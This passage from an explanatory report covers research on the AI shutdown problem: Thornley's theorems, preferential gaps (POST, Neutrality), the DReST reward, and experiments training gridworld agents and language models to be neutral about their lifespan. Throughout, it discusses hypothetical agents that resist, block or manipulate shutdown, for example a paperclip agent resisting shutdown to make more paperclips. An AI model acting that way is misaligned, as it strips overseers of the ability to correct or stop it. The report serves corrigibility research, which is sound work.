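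For example, suppose running undisturbed is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can lower this probability to 0.1, but the effort makes running worth only 9. If shutdown is worth c, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 5 + 0.5c and interfering has 8.1 + 0.1c, so the agent interferes whenever c is below 7.75. If the same effort could raise the probability of a press to 0.9, the agent would do so whenever c is above 10.25. Between these two values, it leaves the button alone.

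If the effort lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025, and as that loss approaches zero, the range narrows to 10. Exact indifference is therefore necessary only when manipulation takes no effort, and Soares and colleagues note that near-equality may be enough when it takes a lot. The safe range also shifts with the agent's circumstances. If the agent wins the lottery, running becomes worth more than before, and a shutdown payoff of 10 is then too low.

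Stuart Armstrong devised a remedy that adjusts the payoff automatically. It adds to the utility of shutdown the utility the agent would have expected if nobody pressed the button, and subtracts the utility it expects from shutdown itself. The agent then never gives up utility to change the probability of a press. Soares and colleagues show that in their version the agent also acts as if nobody will ever press the button, so it won't make even a small effort to ensure that the machines it builds obey a shutdown command.

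An agent can even have a reason to press the button itself. Suppose a fair coin toss gives it a utility of 10 on heads and 0 on tails, so just watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. The adjustment then gives the agent 10 on tails as well, so it builds the arm to get 10 instead of an expected 5.

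Thornley proves three theorems that are more general, because they don't assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These actions differ only in how likely they make a press. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to get without a press will try to prevent one, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. The proof depends mainly on a condition called Better Chances, under which an agent that prefers one lottery to another also prefers to shift probability toward the preferred one.

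Another of the six conditions is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad points out that some natural responses to the theorem reject this condition. He gives the analogy of a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when its owner asks. We would naturally explain this by distinguishing what the dog prefers unconditionally from what it prefers given the request. Thornley agrees that agents with an aversion to tampering would escape the theorem, but he doubts that developers could make the aversion strong and general enough, because "tampering" is a complicated concept and nobody can yet inspect an agent well enough to check what it has learned.

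The Second Theorem explains why indifference is so fragile. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier statement of his proposal, gives a short version of the proof. It uses a short trajectory s and two long ones, l₁ and l₂, where the agent prefers l₂ to l₁. If the agent's preferences are complete, having no preference between two trajectories means being indifferent between them. So if it has no preference between s and l₁, it must prefer l₂ to s, and if it has no preference between s and l₂, it must prefer s to l₁. It can therefore lack a preference between s and at most one of the long trajectories.

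A useful agent makes many such distinctions. For instance, an agent that looks for facts might find 0 to 5 of them in a short trajectory or in a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer at each length. There are then 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one trajectory to the other, which may give it a reason to tamper with the button.

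The Third Theorem covers tampering that requires the agent to give something up. Suppose the agent will give up one fact now for three more later, so it prefers finding 4 facts now and 8 later to finding 5 now and 5 later. Suppose it also prefers finding 5 now and 5 later to finding 5 now and then shutting down. It must then prefer finding 4 now and 8 later to finding 5 now and then shutting down, so it would give up a fact now to keep running. A more patient agent will give up more, but patience is also part of what makes the agent useful.

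The Second and Third Theorems both assume completeness. An agent with preferential gaps can prefer more facts to fewer among trajectories of the same length, yet have no preference between any short trajectory and any long one.

### Preferences within a length but not between lengths

Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when these are the only two options. It lacks a preference if it would choose randomly, sometimes taking X and sometimes Y. This makes preferences easy to test, though the word then means less than it usually does. By this definition, an agent that always takes the left of two identical cups of coffee prefers the left cup.

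An agent may choose randomly between two options because it is indifferent between them or because it has a preferential gap. To tell which, one has to improve one option slightly. If the agent still chooses randomly, it has a gap.

POST has two clauses:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

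Thornley's main example of a badly aligned agent is one that cares only about paperclips. If it satisfies POST, it prefers five paperclips to four when both trajectories have the same length, but chooses randomly between one paperclip in a trajectory of length 1 and a million in a trajectory of length 2. When people have no preference between two options, a large enough change to one of them usually creates a preference. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint chocolate chip ice cream, but will choose the pistachio if the shop puts something bad enough in the mint. Thornley sees no reason why such a gap in preferences should have a maximum size, and a designer who wants the agent to ignore its lifespan needs a gap that no improvement can close. To produce one, he proposes training with DReST, a reward function that gives less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length.

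Outside simple training environments, agents choose between lotteries over trajectories. Two lotteries are same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same set of lengths, even if the probabilities differ. For example, a lottery that gives length 1 with probability 0.9 and length 2 with probability 0.1 is same-length with one that has these probabilities swapped. Thornley extends POST to Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL), under which the agent has no preference between two lotteries unless they are same-length.

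If two lotteries have no trajectory length in common, POST implies that the agent has no preference between any outcome of one and any outcome of the other. By Negative Dominance, it therefore has no preference between the lotteries.

Lotteries that share only some lengths are harder to compare. The table below shows the amount of money and the length that each option gives in three equally likely states of the world.

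| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 |
| B | $2, length 1 | $2, length 1 | $5, length 2 |
| C | $1, length 1 | $4, length 2 | $4, length 2 |
| D | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 |
| E | $5, length 1 | $2, length 2 | $2, length 2 |
| F | $4, length 1 | $4, length 1 | $1, length 2 |

A seemingly natural reason for a money-making agent to prefer A to B leads to circular preferences. A pays a dollar more than B in two states, and their lengths differ in the third. By the same reasoning, the agent would prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A.

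Thornley uses this circle to prove that the agent has no preference between any two lotteries that only partly share their lengths. He assumes that its preferences never go in a circle. His second assumption, Non-Arbitrariness, is that if the agent had a preference between any two such lotteries, it would have one in all the clearest cases, where one option is very likely to turn out better and never turns out worse. A single preference would then commit the agent to the whole circle, so it can't have any. (In the table, "very likely" means two times out of three, but tables with more states produce a circle for any stricter standard.) An agent with preferences in only some of the clear cases would be odd but not inconsistent, so Non-Arbitrariness is a prediction about competent agents rather than a requirement of logic. Developers could also train for POSL directly.

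### Why the agent won't pay to change its lifespan

An agent can have no preference between two outcomes and still care how likely each one is. Thornley rules this out with a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts (ILPACS).

Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to decide which free flavor a customer gets, and the customer has no preference between any of the flavors. The customer will refuse to pay a dollar to bias the wheel toward any flavor. In general, let X be a lottery that gives each Xᵢ with probability pᵢ, where the agent has no preference between any two of the Xᵢ. Let Y be a lottery that gives the Yᵢ with other probabilities, all positive. If each Xᵢ is at least as good as the corresponding Yᵢ, and at least one is better, the agent prefers X to Y.

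Thornley gives two reasons to expect that competent agents won't pay to change the odds between options when they have no preference between them. First, it would be strange for a customer to choose randomly between flavors on Monday and then pay on Tuesday to influence a wheel that picks the flavor. Second, training will discourage such payments. If an agent that fetches coffee takes either of two identical cups, its user has no reason to correct it. If it bribes the barista to hand it the right-hand cup more often, it wastes the user's money, which gives the user a reason to correct it.

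ILPACS and POSL together imply Neutrality, the rule that the agent never gives anything up just to shift probability between lengths. Suppose X and Y are same-length lotteries, and X is at least as good as Y conditional on every length and better conditional on some length. Each lottery can be split into parts, one for each length. The parts of X differ in length, so by POSL the agent has no preference between any two of them. Each part of X is at least as good as the matching part of Y, and at least one is better. By ILPACS, the agent therefore prefers X to Y, however the two lotteries distribute their probability over lengths.

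As worded, though, ILPACS is too strong. Let M be an even chance of 10 paperclips at length 1 and none at length 2, and let a fair coin decide whether the agent gets M or 1 paperclip at length 1. POSL implies that the agent has no preference between M and the 1 paperclip, because they share only one length. Now suppose we offer to raise the chance of M to 0.75, but the agent gets 0 paperclips instead of 1 whenever it doesn't get M. ILPACS requires the agent to refuse. But the offer raises the average from 4 paperclips to 6 conditional on length 1 and changes nothing conditional on length 2, so Neutrality requires the agent to accept. This contradiction disappears if we restrict ILPACS to lotteries X₁, X₂ and so on that have no lengths in common, and the proof of Neutrality needs only this restricted version.

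### Allowing or resisting shutdown

Neutrality matters most when an ordinary maximizer would gain by resisting shutdown. In Thornley's example, people want to shut down the paperclip agent. If it allows this, it makes 1 paperclip at the first timestep and is shut down at the second with probability 0.9. If it resists, it makes none at the first timestep, but the probability of shutdown at the second falls to 0.1. In either case, if it survives the second timestep, it makes 2 more paperclips and shuts down at the third.

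| | Probability of length 1 | Paperclips at length 1 | Probability of length 2 | Paperclips at length 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips in expectation and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. But allowing shutdown yields more paperclips at each length, with 1 instead of 0 at length 1 and 3 instead of 2 at length 2. So, by Neutrality, the agent with no preference about its own lifespan allows shutdown.

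This looks like a familiar mistake. Someone asks a driver for $10 to protect a parked car, and the driver refuses because, whether or not the windshield gets broken, they would rather still have the $10. Refusing is foolish because paying makes a broken windshield much less likely. Thornley answers that the driver prefers paying and having an intact windshield to keeping the money and having a broken one, while the POST agent has no corresponding preference. It doesn't prefer 2 paperclips at length 2 to 1 paperclip at length 1, so by its own preferences it gains nothing from making the longer trajectory more likely.

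Thornley generalizes from this case. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. If some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good for every possible lifespan and better for at least one, the agent prefers it to resisting. Thornley also assumes that the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one, so in these cases it doesn't resist, however many options it has.

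Neutrality doesn't prevent an agent from blocking its own shutdown when it gives up nothing by doing so. For example, the most convenient place for a paperclip factory might be on top of the only shutdown button. Thornley proposes having several ways of shutting the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block all of them by accident.

### Adding up the lengths

Neutrality doesn't determine the choice when one option is better at one lifespan and worse at another, as with most investments. Suppose an agent that makes money for its user can exploit an opportunity for $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next timestep if it is still running. Whichever it chooses, the probability that it is shut down before then is 0.01. Investing earns nothing if the agent is shut down first, so exploiting is better at the shorter lifespan and investing is better at the longer one. To be useful, the agent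 has to weigh the two lifespans against each other.

Thornley assumes that the agent satisfies all four VNM axioms when it compares lotteries of a single length l, so a utility function u_l represents these preferences. To put the functions for different lengths on a common scale, he uses a method that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose a coin toss decides between length 1 and length 2, and the agent chooses whether to earn an extra dollar at length 1 or at length 2. If it is indifferent, the dollar adds the same utility at both lengths. Developers can set the scale by training the agent to be indifferent between particular pairs of lotteries.

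Neutrality+ is then the following rule for same-length lotteries, where X_l stands for X conditional on length l:

choose X over Y if Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l), where the sum runs over all lengths with positive probability.

If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and exploiting scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. A dollar earned at the first timestep counts twice because the agent has it at both lengths, while one earned at the second counts once. In the shutdown example, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting it scores 0 + 2 = 2, so the agent allows it.

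The investment example also shows how the proof works. We can write each option as its utility at length 1 followed by its utility at length 2, so investing is (0, 3) and exploiting is (1, 1). Let A be a lottery with equal chances of both lengths and utilities (0, 2.4). Investing is as good as A at length 1 and better at length 2, so by Neutrality the agent prefers investing to A. Moving 1.2 units of utility from length 2 to length 1 turns A into A*, with utilities (1.2, 1.2). The common scale makes these units equal, so the agent is indifferent between A and A*. But A* is better than exploiting at both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent prefers A* to exploiting. By transitivity, it prefers investing to exploiting.

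With more than two lengths, the proof moves utility between two of them at a time, so it only works if the rest of the lottery doesn't affect the agent's indifference. Thornley assumes that if the agent is indifferent between lotteries X and Y, and X and Y have the same probability of each length, it remains indifferent when the same third lottery Z replaces part of both. A neutral agent can't satisfy this assumption either.

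For example, suppose both lengths are equally likely, X has utilities (1, 0) and Y has utilities (0, 1). Both score 1. If we mix each of them half-and-half with a guaranteed trajectory of length 1 and utility 0, the mixture with X scores only 1/3, while the mixture with Y still scores 1. The proof still works if Z must either have no lengths in common with X and Y or have the same length probabilities as they do.

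Using the same scale at both lengths settles more choices, but in some of them the agent resists shutdown. Suppose that surviving after an attempt to resist would be evidence that the agent is powerful, which raises the number of paperclips it expects to make at length 2 if it resists from 2 to 10. Resisting is then worse at length 1, where the agent expects 0 paperclips rather than 1, and better at length 2, where it expects 10 rather than 3. Neutrality doesn't settle this choice. Under Neutrality+ with the common scale, the agent resists because 0 + 10 is more than 1 + 3.

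Thornley replies that surviving after an attempt that used few resources would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore prefer an attempt that uses so few resources that it hardly changes the probability of shutdown. He also expects this effect to fade as the agent learns how powerful it is. These predictions about the agent's beliefs are plausible, but they don't follow from the theorems.

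### Complete preferences in deployment

A POST agent chooses randomly between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley argues that this doesn't mean it would choose randomly between allowing and resisting shutdown, because a competent agent in the real world never faces a choice between different lengths, only choices that make some lengths more likely than others.

A competent agent doesn't give any length a probability of exactly zero. If it did, and updated its beliefs in the standard way, no evidence could ever change its mind. It would also accept a bet in which it lost everything if that length occurred and gained nothing otherwise. So the agent gives some small probability to running for a long time even if it allows shutdown, and to being shut down early even if it resists. Allow and Resist are therefore same-length lotteries.

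Neutrality+ ranks any two same-length lotteries by their scores, and if the scores are equal, a small improvement to either lottery breaks the tie. (The rule as stated covers finitely many lengths, but it extends to infinitely many if the scales for longer lengths shrink fast enough.) After deployment, the agent chooses only between same-length lotteries, so its preferences over its actual options are complete. Its preferential gaps appear in training, where it can pick a length with certainty. They influence later choices only indirectly, by making the agent ignore how likely each length is.

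If the paperclip agent became certain that allowing shutdown would end its trajectory at length 1, Allow and Resist would share only one length. By POSL it would then have no preference between them, and it would sometimes resist. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of the longer trajectory under Allow would restore its preference for allowing shutdown.

The agent might have a reason to fill the remaining gaps in its preferences to avoid money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent worse off. Thornley answers that it can instead avoid them by resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it.

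### Does a neutral agent reduce to a reward maximizer?

If the agent's preferences are complete wherever it acts, a single reward function might still describe them. The three derivations below were worked out for this report, although Thornley describes the idea behind the first and proves the result of the second with a different example.

**When actions don't affect the length.** Let p(l) be the probability of length l, and suppose it is the same for every available action. Give each trajectory of length l the utility u_l divided by p(l). The expected utility of an option X is then

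Σ p(l) · u_l(X_l) / p(l) = Σ u_l(X_l),

which is the score that X has under Neutrality+. The agent therefore chooses exactly as an expected utility maximizer would. In the investment example, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99, so a dollar has a weight of 100 at length 1 and about 1.01 at length 2. The maximizer's expected utilities are again 3 for investing and 2 for exploiting.

But the weights depend on the probabilities. If both lengths were equally likely, each dollar would have a weight of 2 at either length, so the agent would correspond to a different utility function. Designers who know the probabilities in advance can choose scales proportional to them, and the agent then maximizes expected dollars. As Thornley notes, suitable scales can make a neutral agent act as if the lengths had any fixed probabilities. But the agent can't act as if its choices changed those probabilities.

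**When actions do affect the length.** Consider three lotteries over lengths 1 and 2, all with utility 0 at length 2.

| Lottery | Probability of length 1 | Utility at length 1 | Score under Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Half X, half Z | 0.7 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Half Y, half Z | 0.3 | 0.183 | 0.183 |

In the mixture of X and Z, the total probability of length 1 is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.7, of which 0.45 has utility 1, so the average utility at length 1 is 0.45/0.7 ≈ 0.643. In the mixture of Y and Z, the corresponding average is (0.05 × 1.1)/0.3 ≈ 0.183. The agent therefore prefers the mixture with X, even though it prefers Y to X. This violates independence, so by the VNM theorem, neither expected utility nor the expected sum of any reward function can represent the agent's ranking, even though its preferences are complete in deployment.

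The reversal happens because the agent judges each length by an average, and Y reaches length 1 so rarely that most of the length-1 cases in its mixture with Z come from Z. This also fits the conflict between incomplete preferences, independence and Negative Dominance, since a neutral agent gives up independence and satisfies Negative Dominance. X can score higher than Y only if X is better at some length, and then some trajectory in X must be better than some trajectory of the same length in Y.

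The agent does reduce to a reward maximizer in the limit as its influence on its own lifespan approaches zero. Suppose that X gives length 1 with probability 0.5 + d, Y gives it with probability 0.5 − d, and the utilities are the same as before. A maximizer that uses the weights for equally likely lengths values X at 1 + 2d and Y at 1.1 − 2.2d, so it agrees with the neutral agent that Y is better as long as d is below about 0.024. Resisting shutdown is an attempt to have a large influence on lifespan, so the agent departs from reward maximization in the situation it was designed for.

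An agent that drops only completeness, keeping transitivity, independence and continuity, has a set of utility functions and prefers one lottery to another only when every function ranks the first higher. Such an agent satisfies POST if each function counts paperclips and adds a bonus b for trajectories of length 1, and the set contains one function for every value of b, positive or negative. All the functions then rank trajectories of the same length in the same order, but their rankings of any two trajectories of different lengths conflict, because a large enough bonus or penalty outweighs any difference in paperclips.

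In the shutdown example, a function with bonus b gives Allow an expected utility of 1.2 + 0.9b and Resist an expected utility of 1.8 + 0.1b. Allow is better if b is above 0.75, and Resist is better if b is below it. Since the set contains functions of both kinds, the agent has no preference between allowing and resisting shutdown.

The same result holds for any set that satisfies POST, as long as each function is linear in paperclips at each length. Such a function ranks Allow above Resist exactly when it ranks 1.125 paperclips at length 1 above 1.875 at length 2. By POST, some function in the set ranks 1 paperclip at length 1 above 2 at length 2, so it ranks Allow higher. Another ranks 1 paperclip at length 2 above 2 at length 1, so it ranks Resist higher.

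Neutrality therefore comes from ILPACS, not from having incomplete preferences about length. This agent violates ILPACS because it has no preference between leaving the probabilities of the two lengths alone and giving up a paperclip to shift them. On Thornley's behavioral definition, an agent without a preference chooses randomly, so this one would sometimes resist shutdown.

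## How can reward training produce an agent with incomplete preferences?

Thornley's proposal needs an agent that chooses randomly between trajectories of different lengths, but ordinary reward training tends to remove randomness. Every finite Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy. In each state some action has the highest expected total reward, and an agent that always takes it gives up no expected reward. If two actions tie, the agent can always take the same one. An agent trained to the optimum may therefore never choose randomly.

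A designer could try to create ties by giving the best short trajectory and the best long one equal rewards. Choosing randomly between them would then be optimal, but so would always choosing the short one, and training would not favor the first policy over the second. A tie also amounts to indifference, which any small improvement to either trajectory breaks, whereas POST requires a preferential gap.

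The entropy bonus that many algorithms give for random choice has a similar weakness. With a bonus of weight 1, an agent choosing between rewards of 2 and 3 takes the larger one with probability 0.73. If the larger reward rises to 10, that probability rises above 0.999. The bonus also makes the agent choose randomly between a good and a bad trajectory of the same length, when it should prefer the good one.

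*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by restricting what the agent knows. The agent plays the same short game many times, and its reward in each game depends on what it did in earlier ones, but it can't remember those games or tell which game it is in. Because the reward depends on something the agent doesn't observe, the theorem about deterministic policies doesn't apply to the policies it can follow.

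### A reward that depends on earlier choices

The game takes place in a gridworld, a small grid of cells where the agent moves up, down, left or right. Some cells contain coins of different values, and one contains a button that delays shutdown. The agent presses the button by entering its cell. In the main gridworld, the game ends after 4 timesteps, or after 8 if the agent presses the button. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 on the short trajectory and 3 on the long one.

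Thornley and colleagues call each game a mini-episode and the whole series a meta-episode. Their reward function is DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). In mini-episode i, a coin earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · (c/m).

Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the largest total value the agent could collect on a trajectory of the length it has chosen. Dividing by m makes the best short trajectory and the best long one equally rewarding. The number a counts how often the agent has chosen this length earlier in the series, and k is the number of available lengths. The constant λ lies strictly between 0 and 1. (Both c and m can include the usual discount for later rewards.)

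If the agent had chosen each length equally often in the first i − 1 mini-episodes, it would have chosen each one (i − 1)/k times. The exponent is positive for a length the agent has chosen more often than that, which reduces the reward for choosing it again, and negative for a length it has chosen less often, which raises the reward.

In an example with two mini-episodes, two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that always collects the best coin for the length it chooses receives a reward of 1 in the first mini-episode. In the second, it receives 0.9^0.5 ≈ 0.949 if it repeats the first length and 0.9^(−0.5) ≈ 1.054 if it switches.

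| Policy | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Always the same length | 1.949 |
| Each length with probability 0.5 | 2.001 |
| One length, then the other | 2.054 |

Switching yields the most reward, but an agent that can't tell the two mini-episodes apart can't switch deliberately, so it has to use the same probabilities in both. If it chooses the long trajectory with probability p, its expected total reward is about 1.949 + 0.211·p(1 − p), which is highest when p = 0.5.

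### USEFULNESS, NEUTRALITY and the theorem

Two measures, which Thornley and colleagues write in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words, correspond to the two clauses of POST. USEFULNESS is the expected fraction of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen:

USEFULNESS = Σ Pr(L = l) · E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l).

L is the trajectory's length, C is the value of the coins collected, and the maximum is over all possible policies. Suppose an agent chooses each length half the time and collects all the available coin value on short trajectories but two thirds of it on long ones. Its USEFULNESS is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.667 ≈ 0.83.

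NEUTRALITY is the entropy of the agent's distribution over lengths, measured in bits:

NEUTRALITY = −Σ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l).

With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.47, and a fixed choice scores 0.

An agent that always presses the button and takes the coin worth 3 has a USEFULNESS of 1 and a NEUTRALITY of 0. An agent that always leaves the button alone and takes the coin worth 2 gets the same scores, although it collects less. The equal scores are deliberate, because a measure of total coin value would reward the agent for always choosing the longer trajectory.

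Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that, in any meta-episode with more than one mini-episode, every policy that maximizes expected return under DReST is maximally USEFUL and maximally NEUTRAL. It is maximally USEFUL because the factor with λ is always positive, so collecting more of the available value increases the return whatever length the agent chooses. For NEUTRAL, they argue that making the probabilities of two lengths equal always increases the return, since the agent then repeats the same length less often.

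The second half is too strong as stated. Suppose λ = 0.01 and there are five mini-episodes. If the agent has avoided a length four times in a row, the reward for choosing it in the fifth is 0.01^(−2) = 10,000. Choosing each length with probability 0.5 gives an expected total of about 811, but choosing one with probability 0.2 and the other with 0.8 gives about 973, because a run of four followed by a switch is then more likely. The proof equalizes the probabilities one mini-episode at a time and wrongly assumes that this never lowers the return from later mini-episodes. That return can fall because the reward for a length grows the longer the agent avoids it.

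The error matters little at realistic settings. With λ = 0.9, an even split is still the best policy for a series of 32 mini-episodes. For 64, a split of about 68% to 32% earns slightly more reward than an even one (67.6 against 66.9), and its NEUTRALITY is still 0.90. DReST always favors some randomness over choosing the same length every time, because from the second mini-episode onward any length not yet chosen earns more reward than the repeated one.

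### What does a DReST agent maximize?

Over the whole series, the ideal DReST agent is a reward maximizer. It follows the policy with the highest expected return among those it can carry out, and the usual training methods find this policy.

Within one mini-episode, however, no reward function over trajectories ranks the options as the agent does, just as no utility function fits the holidaymaker's three options. The agent always prefers a long trajectory with a coin worth 2 to a long one with a coin worth 1, but it chooses randomly between a short trajectory with a coin worth 1 and whichever of these long ones is the best available. DReST can still train these preferences because m changes with the coins on offer and the reward for each length changes with the agent's earlier choices.

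An agent can learn from rewards and still have preferences that no reward function represents. During training, the reward function scores series of trajectories, but the agent's choices among single trajectories after training determine its preferences.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) points out that setting λ and m to 1 turns DReST back into the ordinary reward c. The agent can behave like an ordinary reward maximizer well before λ reaches 1. Suppose we set m to 1, so that the best short trajectory gives a reward of 2 and the best long one gives 3, and let the agent play two mini-episodes. With λ = 0.5, its best policy chooses the long trajectory with probability 0.74. Once λ reaches 25/36, or about 0.69, it always chooses the long one.

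Memory also removes the randomness. If the agent knows how often it has chosen each length, the counts become part of its state, and the problem is again an ordinary Markov decision process with a deterministic optimal policy. In a series of two mini-episodes, this policy is to choose one length and then the other.

In longer series, strict alternation is not the best plan. With three mini-episodes and λ = 0.9, choosing short, short, long earns 3.060, while short, long, short earns 3.054. Over 64 mini-episodes, alternating earns about 65.7, which is less than random choice earns on average. Choosing 32 short trajectories and then 32 long ones earns about 102, because the first long trajectory earns more than five times the usual reward.

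An agent that followed such a schedule would spread its choices evenly over the series, but it would still have a preference on each occasion, because it would reliably choose whichever length came next. When that was a long trajectory, the agent might have a reason to resist shutdown. Measuring only the overall frequencies would miss this, so the designer also has to test whether the agent's choice is random given everything it remembers.

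### Tabular agents

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on simple agents that store action probabilities for each state in a table. They used REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. Algorithms that instead learn a value for each action and take the highest-valued one can't normally learn a random policy. Converting the values into probabilities doesn't solve this, because the agent then keeps some chance of taking every action, including bad ones.

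The experiment used ten agents trained with DReST and ten "default" agents trained with the ordinary reward. Each agent played 131,072 mini-episodes. For the DReST agents, these were grouped into 2,048 series of 64, with λ = 0.9.

| Reward function | USEFULNESS | NEUTRALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.936 | 0.199 |
| DReST | 0.900 | 0.995 |

The default agents pressed the button almost every time. Their NEUTRALITY of 0.199 corresponds to choosing the short trajectory about 3% of the time. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, then went for the coin worth 3 if they had pressed it and the coin worth 2 if they hadn't. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the default agents, although they also had to learn to vary the trajectory length. Thornley and colleagues explain that the agents learn both behaviors from every mini-episode.

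Results in eight other gridworlds were similar. In one, the best coin was available only on the short trajectory, and the long one offered only a coin worth 1. Default agents always chose the short trajectory, while DReST agents still chose randomly. In another, the two trajectories offered coins of equal value, but default agents still settled on the short one, so equal coins were not enough to produce random choice. In a third, the best coin was so far away that neither kind of agent learned to collect it, and DReST agents scored high on NEUTRALITY but not on USEFULNESS.

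These gridworlds also help test whether the agents have preferential gaps or are merely indifferent. In one, DReST agents chose randomly between a short and a long trajectory, each with a coin worth 1. In another, agents chose randomly even though the long trajectory's coin was worth 2. This fits a preferential gap, which requires the choice to stay random when one option improves slightly. But Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for each gridworld, so no single agent showed this pattern.

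Outside a gridworld, developers may not know the maximum m, so they can't make the lengths exactly equal in reward. To test this case, Thornley and colleagues ran another experiment in which they dropped the division by m and varied one coin's value from 0.01 to 100 while keeping the other at 1. When neither coin was worth more than ten times the other, NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5, which means that the agents chose the less likely length at least 11% of the time.

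The factor with λ explains this tolerance. Each extra choice of one length multiplies its reward, relative to the other length, by 0.9. A coin worth ten times as much therefore loses its advantage after about 22 extra choices, and a series of 64 is long enough for that to happen. A smaller λ would offset larger differences in coin value.

Thornley and colleagues argue that an uneven random choice is good enough. If an agent freely flips a biased coin to decide between two options, and on another occasion pays to bias the coin further, it could have saved its money by choosing one option more often. If they are right, developers need some randomness between lengths but not an even split.

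A smaller λ and a longer series strengthen the incentive to vary lengths, but they also make training less stable. After 63 repetitions of one length with λ = 0.9, choosing the other length gives about 27.6 times its usual reward. Thornley and colleagues capped rewards at 5 when they tried 40 combinations of λ and series length. Even with the cap, a low λ with a long series reduced USEFULNESS, while a high λ with a short series left NEUTRALITY low.

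### Gridworlds the agents had never seen

The tabular agents could learn only the gridworld they were trained on. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on many gridworlds and tested them on new ones. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, which both adjust the probabilities of actions and estimate how much reward to expect. The training set had 976 gridworlds, made by reflecting, rotating and shifting 34 originals. They trained five agents with each algorithm for 100 million timesteps, using λ = 0.9 and 32 mini-episodes per series.

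| Agent | USEFULNESS in training | USEFULNESS in testing | NEUTRALITY in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

DReST agents kept much of their randomness in unfamiliar gridworlds and collected a larger share of the available coins there than default agents. The larger share surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suggest that random choice prevents overfitting because an agent that varies its route learns more than one way through each gridworld.

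This explanation is plausible, but some of the advantage may come from extra tuning. For PPO, Cullen and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings for the DReST agents and only 18 for the default ones. The result is therefore stronger support for the claim that DReST need not make agents less competent in this setting than for the claim that it makes them more competent.

PPO agents did much better in testing when they had trained on a wider variety of gridworlds. After 20 million timesteps, agents trained on only the 34 original gridworlds scored 0.524 on NEUTRALITY and 0.510 on USEFULNESS, while those trained on all 976 scored 0.805 and 0.739. To acquire a general lack of preference between lengths, the agents needed many different examples of it as well as a reward function that favored it.

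### Language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained language models, and this part of their paper differs considerably between its two versions. In the first version, they trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on gridworlds described in words. The model chose from a list of options, such as pressing the button and collecting the more valuable coin. Coins were worth up to 25 in the training prompts and 30 to 55 in the test prompts.

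The model trained with the ordinary reward always pressed the button and took the more valuable coin. The model trained with DReST took the best long option in 436 of 1,000 test prompts and the best short option in the other 564, with an average NEUTRALITY of 0.966. This is better evidence of a preferential gap than the tabular agents gave, because the same model kept choosing randomly while the coin values varied across prompts.

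The model's explanations were less consistent than its choices. When it pressed the button, it might write that pressing gave access to the more valuable coin, and when it didn't, that pressing would bring no immediate advantage. DReST demonstrably changed the distribution of the model's answers, but these explanations may have had little to do with how it chose, because the prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning.

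The revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, from later in 2026, uses two larger models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta. Its 2,048 training prompts cover 40 kinds of task instead of only gridworlds. Each prompt offers a good and a bad trajectory of each length. The 500 test prompts involve kinds of task that don't appear in training. Cullen and colleagues measure the models' choices by reading the probability of each answer directly.

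After DReST training, the average probability that Qwen gave the long trajectories fell from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's fell from 0.789 to 0.502. NEUTRALITY rose from 0.009 to 0.998 for Qwen and from 0.709 to 0.999 for Llama. USEFULNESS stayed at 1.000 for Qwen and rose from 0.944 to 1.000 for Llama, so both models still avoided the bad trajectories.

The first version compared DReST with training on the ordinary reward, and found that the DReST model took considerably longer to reach maximum USEFULNESS. The revised version instead compares each model with itself before training, so it can't measure how much extra training DReST requires. The figures for PPO and A2C are the same in both versions.

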